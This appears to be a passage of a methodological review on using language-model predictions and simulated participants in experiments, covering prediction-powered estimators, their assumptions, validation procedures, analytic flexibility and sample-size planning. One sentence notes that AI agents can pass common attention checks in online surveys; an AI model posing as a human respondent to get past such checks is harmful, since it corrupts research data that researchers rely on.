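van Loon and Kanopka derive estimators for randomised experiments that combine human answers with predictions and remain unbiased even in small samples. Unbiased here means right on average over many repetitions. Their software guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), compares seven estimators, which differ mainly in two respects.

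Some methods use a separate weight for each group, which helps when a model predicts answers better in one condition than in the other. The package estimates the weights on one half of the human data and applies them to the other half, then swaps the halves, so that no participant's answer affects the weight applied to it.

Other estimators use two predictions per person, one with the treatment and one without. Suppose a model predicts that one person would give a rating of 5.0 without the treatment and 4.5 with it, and that another would give 3.0 and 2.5. The two people's predicted ratings differ by two points, but the predicted effect is −0.5 for both, so the average predicted effect has much less sampling error than the average ratings do. If the predicted effect is the same for everyone, the variance falls by the full ρ² however few additional people there are, so the additional sample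 contributes nothing. The method amounts to adjusting each human participant's answer for a predicted baseline, as experimenters have long done with pre-test scores.

The guide's example uses simulated data with a true effect of 0.3, from 200 people and 1,000 additional sets of predictions. The difference between the human averages is 0.50, with a standard error of 0.133. The most flexible estimator gives 0.18, with a standard error of 0.096. This estimate is closer to the true effect, but its interval (−0.01 to 0.37) includes zero and the human-only interval does not. A more precise estimate can therefore make a significant result non-significant when the effect in the human sample was too large by chance.

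van Loon and Kanopka also use the simulated data to plan a study with a budget of $5,000, at $5 per human response and one cent per prediction. The software recommends 970 people and two predictions for each of 7,500 others, instead of 1,000 people and no predictions. The expected standard error falls from 0.060 to 0.043. But the simulated predictions correlate with the outcomes at about 0.64 and 0.77, far above the correlations in the studies of real people. With one prediction per person, the variance formula implies that a correlation of about 0.18 is needed just to make up for the 30 people given up. Only one of Wang and colleagues' 12 experiments exceeded it.

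### Where the assumptions fail

PPI assumes that the model's average error is the same in the human sample and the larger sample, but not that the predictions are accurate. The simplest way to ensure this is to draw both samples at random from the same population. Researchers cannot use a sample of students to correct predictions for all adults unless they can reweight it correctly, and invented personas may not match any real population.

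In their party survey, Wang and colleagues estimated the correction on the original respondents and applied it to predictions for a different sample, the members of the digital-twin panel. As they increased the number of human answers from 25 to 500, the gap between GPT-4.1-mini's corrected results and the original human results shrank from 15 points to 3.5. For Llama 4 Scout, the gap stayed at about 30 points. More human answers could not close it, because the model's predictions for the two samples differed by about that much. Nobody had asked the panel the survey's questions, so it is unclear whether the panel really differs from the original respondents or the correction failed.

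The predictions for both samples also have to come from the same process. Changing the prompt or the model between the two samples changes the error as well. Commercial models can change without the researcher knowing, and Ludwig and colleagues point to evidence that GPT-4o's answers to identical prompts varied from month to month. Generating all the predictions together, in random order, reduces this risk.

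The model must not have learned the human answers used for the correction. If it had memorised them, its error on those people would be close to zero, and the researcher would subtract almost nothing from predictions that could be badly wrong for everyone else. The vaccination study therefore kept its pilot separate from the human sample used for correction. This requirement is weaker than Ludwig and colleagues' ban on leakage, because a model that was trained on reports of similar experiments can still provide valid predictions. The answers used for correction must also come from people, which researchers running online surveys can no longer assume because AI agents can pass common attention checks.

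Finally, the human sample has to be large enough to estimate the error and the weight. In the Ghanaian vaccination trial, the sample came from 45 villages, and only 3 of the 81 people in the $10 group had been vaccinated. The predictions produced no gain distinguishable from zero. Since everyone in a village received the same treatment, each village counted as little more than one observation. Spreading the same number of participants over 134 villages would have reduced the standard error by 31% to 41% without any predictions, about as much as continuing to sample whole villages but measuring 2.7 times as many people.

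## Deciding whether a given conclusion can rest on synthetic data

Prediction-powered inference needs human answers from the study itself. Researchers who have none usually have to judge a synthetic result by how well the same model reproduced earlier human experiments. They should decide what counts as success before they see the results, because a model can often fail by one measure and succeed by another.

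### A procedure

Suppose a health agency has written ten text messages that encourage flu vaccination. It can send only one and wants a model to choose it.

1. Write down the exact conclusion. Here it is that the model's first choice will raise vaccination by more than the average message in the set. The agency does not need to know the size of each effect or which groups respond most.
2. Choose a matching statistic and a tolerance. The agency could take the human effect of the model's first choice, subtract the average human effect of all the messages, and require a gain of at least one percentage point. A high correlation across the messages would not be enough, since a model can put nine of them in the right order and still misplace the best one.
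3. Fix the model, the prompt and the analysis. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends registering the prompt variations, the model's version and temperature, the planned robustness checks and the limits of the claims.
4. Test the model on held-out human studies of the same kind, with similar messages, outcomes and populations. If the gain has a standard deviation of two points across studies, the average over four studies has a standard error of one point, so a gain of one point could easily be luck. Sixteen studies would halve that error.
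5. Compare the model with cheap alternatives. Choosing at random has an expected gain of zero, and asking a few experts costs little.
6. Repeat the test with other reasonable prompts and models. If they choose different messages, the choice depends heavily on the setup.
7. Report every run, including refusals and unusable output.

Which prompt works best also depends on the statistic being estimated. Li and Ji selected prompts for their climate simulations using only control-group participants, as a researcher must when no treatment results exist. In all three models, adding example answers gave the most accurate individual answers but increased treatment-effect error in eight of nine model-outcome combinations. A prompt instructing the model to reason from values to beliefs to behaviour reduced that error in eight of the nine, but selecting by individual accuracy would not have consistently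 picked it.

Li and Ji's results also show why simple baselines are necessary. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, nearly matching two conventional regressions, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4.3 for the regressions.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* is a good example of held-out testing. Vivalt used only results released after each model's training cutoff, and hid the forecasts during the review of which questions matched which published results so that a reviewer could not discard inconvenient cases. Vivalt also required the models to flag any result they recalled, and repeated the analysis leaving out one paper at a time.

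Another baseline, from Vivalt, is to predict a new result from a meta-analysis of earlier studies of the same intervention and outcome. This method had a median error of 0.093 standard deviations in an older collection of development research, compared with 0.053 for GPT-6 Astra on the new papers. The comparison is rough because the two sets of studies differ.

Researchers without their own collection of studies can start with HumanStudy-Bench, the open platform on which Liu and colleagues rebuilt their twelve. But those twelve are well known, so they are probably in the models' training data.

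### How far the researcher's choices change the result

In *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models*, first posted in 2025, Jamie Cummins measured how much simulated results depend on the setup. The first study used 85 people who had answered two questionnaires, one about whether the world is just and one about their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Their scores on the two correlated at 0.26. Cummins simulated the same people in 252 ways, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and whether the model saw the questions together or separately.

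The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong positive relationship, none, or a clear negative one, depending on which defensible setup they chose. Even small changes to the setup could change the conclusion. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 came closest to the human figure, with a correlation of 0.24, but the same setup gave 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

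Some of the simulations' apparent error comes from uncertainty in the human correlation, whose 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the 0.26 by which the simulations typically missed the human correlation. But the simulated correlations at a temperature of 0 had a standard deviation of 0.37, much larger than the roughly 0.1 expected from sampling error in a group of 85.

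The noisy benchmark makes it easy to find a setup that looks good by luck. In 99.7% of the splits, at least one setup matched one half of the human data more closely than the other half did. Cummins then tried a fairer method, choosing the best setup on one half and testing it on the other. The chosen setup's correlation was off by 0.003 on the first half and by 0.381 on the second.

This procedure worked better with more people. Cummins' second study used 500 respondents from an election survey. Argyle and colleagues had used the same survey to test whether GPT-3 reproduces associations between items such as ideology, church attendance and vote. Of Cummins' 66 setups, 53 produced enough usable answers. Their match between human and synthetic associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the original GPT-3 sample. The setup that did best on one half of the respondents scored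 0.877 on that half and 0.804 on the other.

A setup that works for one question may not work for another. GPT-3.5 with full profiles and a temperature of 1.5 was the best setup in the second study but worse than about three quarters of the setups in the first. In the first study, setups that ranked individuals more accurately on belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the questionnaires. Cummins found no general advantage for newer models, though the newest were small versions of GPT-5. Neither study included a treatment, so the ranges for treatment effects could be wider or narrower.

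Cummins recommends a specification curve, a chart that shows the results from every plausible setup in order of size. Readers can then see whether a conclusion holds in most setups or only a few.

Stable results offer only limited reassurance. Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey on meat alternatives and measured how consistently human and synthetic samples each reproduced their own results from week to week across 123 variables, according to a November 2026 summary by CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break. Synthetic samples generated in one batch from a single prompt had a pass rate of 0.59. Building the respondents one after another raised the rate to 0.75, and creating a diverse set of personas first and then expanding it raised the rate to 0.86, close to the 0.87 for people.

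Agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all synthetic conditions. The better procedures had mostly made the samples repeat the same errors. Repeating a simulation therefore cannot replace a comparison with people, although a result that changes from run to run is already too unreliable to use.

### What a wrong size costs

An exaggerated effect can mislead researchers even if they use the simulation only to plan a human study. A Stanford University article (2025) lists estimating the best sample size as one use of simulated participants.

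Suppose a simulation gives a Cohen's d of 0.4. A study planned around that effect needs about 99 people per group for 80% power. If the true effect is 0.2, the study has only about 29% power and would have needed about 394 people per group to reach 80%. The planned sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the simulated effect, so larger exaggerations leave the study with even less power. With a simulated d of 0.8, the researcher would recruit about 26 people per group and have about 11% power to detect the true effect of 0.2.

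With 99 people per group, the study will most likely find no significant effect, and the researcher may abandon a treatment that works. A significant result would also be misleading. An estimate has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and significant estimates average about 0.37, so the result would appear to confirm the simulated 0.4 even though the true effect is half that size.

When simulated answers vary too little, Cohen's d can double even if the model predicts the shift in points correctly. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* warns that this narrow spread makes estimates of the required sample size far too low. Dividing the simulated shift by a standard deviation from earlier human data removes this part of the error.

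If the shift itself may be too large, it is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would matter in practice, which requires no simulation. In a blog post, Jessica Hullman suggests using the model differently, to generate data sets under various assumptions about the effect's size and variability. The researcher can then see how well the plan would work if the effect were half as large as hoped.

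*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes addressing low statistical power by generating more synthetic responses. In its example, which has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, replacing 100 human responses with 1,000 synthetic ones raises power from about 52% to over 99.9%. The extra responses add certainty only about the effect in the model, although the paper calls the result a virtually certain detection of the true effect.

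### The dispute over replacing people

Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Simulating Subjects*, argue for simulating people on the grounds that models learn the perspectives and styles of many social groups from online text. Hullman and colleagues associate the two researchers with **validate-then-simulate**, the strategy of using only a model once its results have matched human results in a related setting. This strategy is most attractive when human data are hard or impossible to collect, as with past attitudes or experiments as ethically risky as the Stanford prison experiment.

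Researchers have accepted a cheap substitute before, after enough successful comparisons. Zhu and colleagues point out that political scientists came to rely on workers from online labour markets because treatment effects in those samples repeatedly matched those in established samples, even though the workers were not representative of the population. But those workers were people, who read and react to a treatment much as other people do. A researcher who uses a model instead must also show that its reactions match theirs.

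The approach is weakest for hard-to-reach groups, where it would be most useful. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) notes that these groups have the weakest benchmark by definition, because the lack of human data that motivates the simulation also prevents anyone from checking it. Kozlowski and Evans themselves list six weaknesses of current models, including bias, uniformity and the lack of a body, and caution that validating against human data is still essential.

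A more rigorous version is possible for a limited set of questions. In a study described by Hullman and colleagues, Manning and Horton (2025) defined a complete population of scenarios by varying the features of a task, such as the number of players and the money at stake. They collected human answers for a random sample of these scenarios, then used part of the sample to choose prompts and the rest to measure the model's error. The measured error applies, within a known margin, to the whole population but not to scenarios outside it, even if the model had memorised some of the scenarios.

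Researchers who favour **simulate-then-validate** use models only to decide what to test on people. *Position* (2025), by Jacy Anthis and colleagues, argues that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, and Zhu and colleagues recommend them for finding treatments worth testing in human groups. The conclusion then rests on human data, so an error in the simulation wastes time and money but is not published as a finding.

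How much this helps depends on how well the model ranks the candidates. If the true and simulated effects are roughly normally distributed and correlate at r, the model's first choice among ten treatments beats the average treatment by

expected gain ≈ 1.54 · r · SD(h)

where SD(h) is the standard deviation of the true human effects and 1.54 is the expected value of the largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 2 points and r = 0.5, the expected gain is about 1.5 points, compared with 3.1 for a perfect ranking. Testing the top three on people would recover part of the difference.

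Hullman and colleagues point out that many studies look for small effects, where even a little bias can reverse the sign. They cite simulations by Manning and colleagues (2024) that got the sign right for 10 of 12 causal relationships and failed on two of the smaller ones. When researchers use a model to screen treatments, human tests will expose the useless ones that pass, but researchers will miss the good ones that were screened out unless they also test a few of those. Researchers may also drift towards questions that models can handle, such as reactions to written messages, and mistake that range for the whole field.

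Hullman and colleagues accept simulation for exploration. For **confirmatory claims**, which test a hypothesis stated in advance, they require designs that include human data and correct the model's bias. They argue that scientists already reject causal estimates that lack stated assumptions, such as random assignment, and should not make an exception for a model because its answers look plausible. Even many matches with human results in other settings cannot guarantee that the model's errors in a new setting are unrelated to the treatment.

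One objection to this rule is that it gives up most of the promised savings. In the applications Hullman and colleagues review, adding predictions made the estimates only slightly more precise. They ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the bias would be just as happy to use those answers alone. They think the added complexity is most likely to be worthwhile where precision is valuable and human data are expensive, as in health research.

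Other critics reject substitution altogether. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, identifies six fallacies behind the idea:

- treating the prediction of tokens as human intelligence;
- assuming that a model represents the average person;
- taking agreement between models and people as an explanation of how people think;
- attributing human qualities to models;
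- reducing people to fixed identities;
- using models as a primary source of evidence about the human mind.

Lin argues that models lack the bodily and social experience that grounds human thought. Lin still thinks they can serve as simulators of language and as cognitive models, provided that human data corroborate what researchers learn from them.

Some of the six objections don't bear on whether an estimate is accurate. A simple regression has no mind or experience either, yet it predicted who would get vaccinated in the Swedish trial about as well as the language models did. The objections about average people and fixed identities are more relevant because they describe errors that researchers have measured, such as too little variety within groups and exaggerated differences between them.

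Recht distinguishes measuring from forecasting. An election forecast can use any information that works, including economic data, and doesn't require interviews with voters. A measurement of public opinion has to be connected to the opinions themselves, and Recht sees no reason to believe that a chatbot's answers are. Citing Vivalt's results, Recht grants that language models are excellent at prediction.

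That concession allows conclusions based on a model, so long as researchers present them as forecasts. A health agency choosing between messages needs to know how many people will get vaccinated, which can be counted, and a forecast from a method with a good record on similar trials may serve it well. Presenting conclusions as forecasts matters more when the outcome is an attitude, which researchers can observe only through people's answers. In either case, the record has to come from the method in use, and Vivalt's results are for direct forecasts, not simulated participants.

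Hullman makes a more practical objection in *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025). Researchers eventually have to collect enough human results to validate a simulation. This is a serious burden for a single study, but a smaller one if many later studies of the same kind can use the same validation.

### Evidence required for each use

The table shows how the procedure applies to five common uses. For each use, the held-out studies should be similar to the planned study and absent from the model's training data.

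| Use | What the held-out human studies must show | Human data still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening ideas | Ideas the model favours succeed more often than ideas chosen at random or by experts, and it rejects few good ones | A test of the favoured ideas and of a few rejected ones |
| Ranking messages | The model's first choices have larger human effects than the average message and than experts' choices | A trial of the top few messages |
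| Planning sample size | Simulated shifts in points are about the right size, or a correction makes them so | The standard deviation of people's answers to the same question |
| Estimating an effect | Errors stay within the tolerance and are smaller than those of a zero forecast and of the average effect in earlier studies | For a confirmatory claim, a sample from the target population to correct the model's bias |
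| Testing moderation | The model predicts the differences between groups' effects, in studies large enough to measure those differences | An experiment with enough people in each group to detect the interaction |
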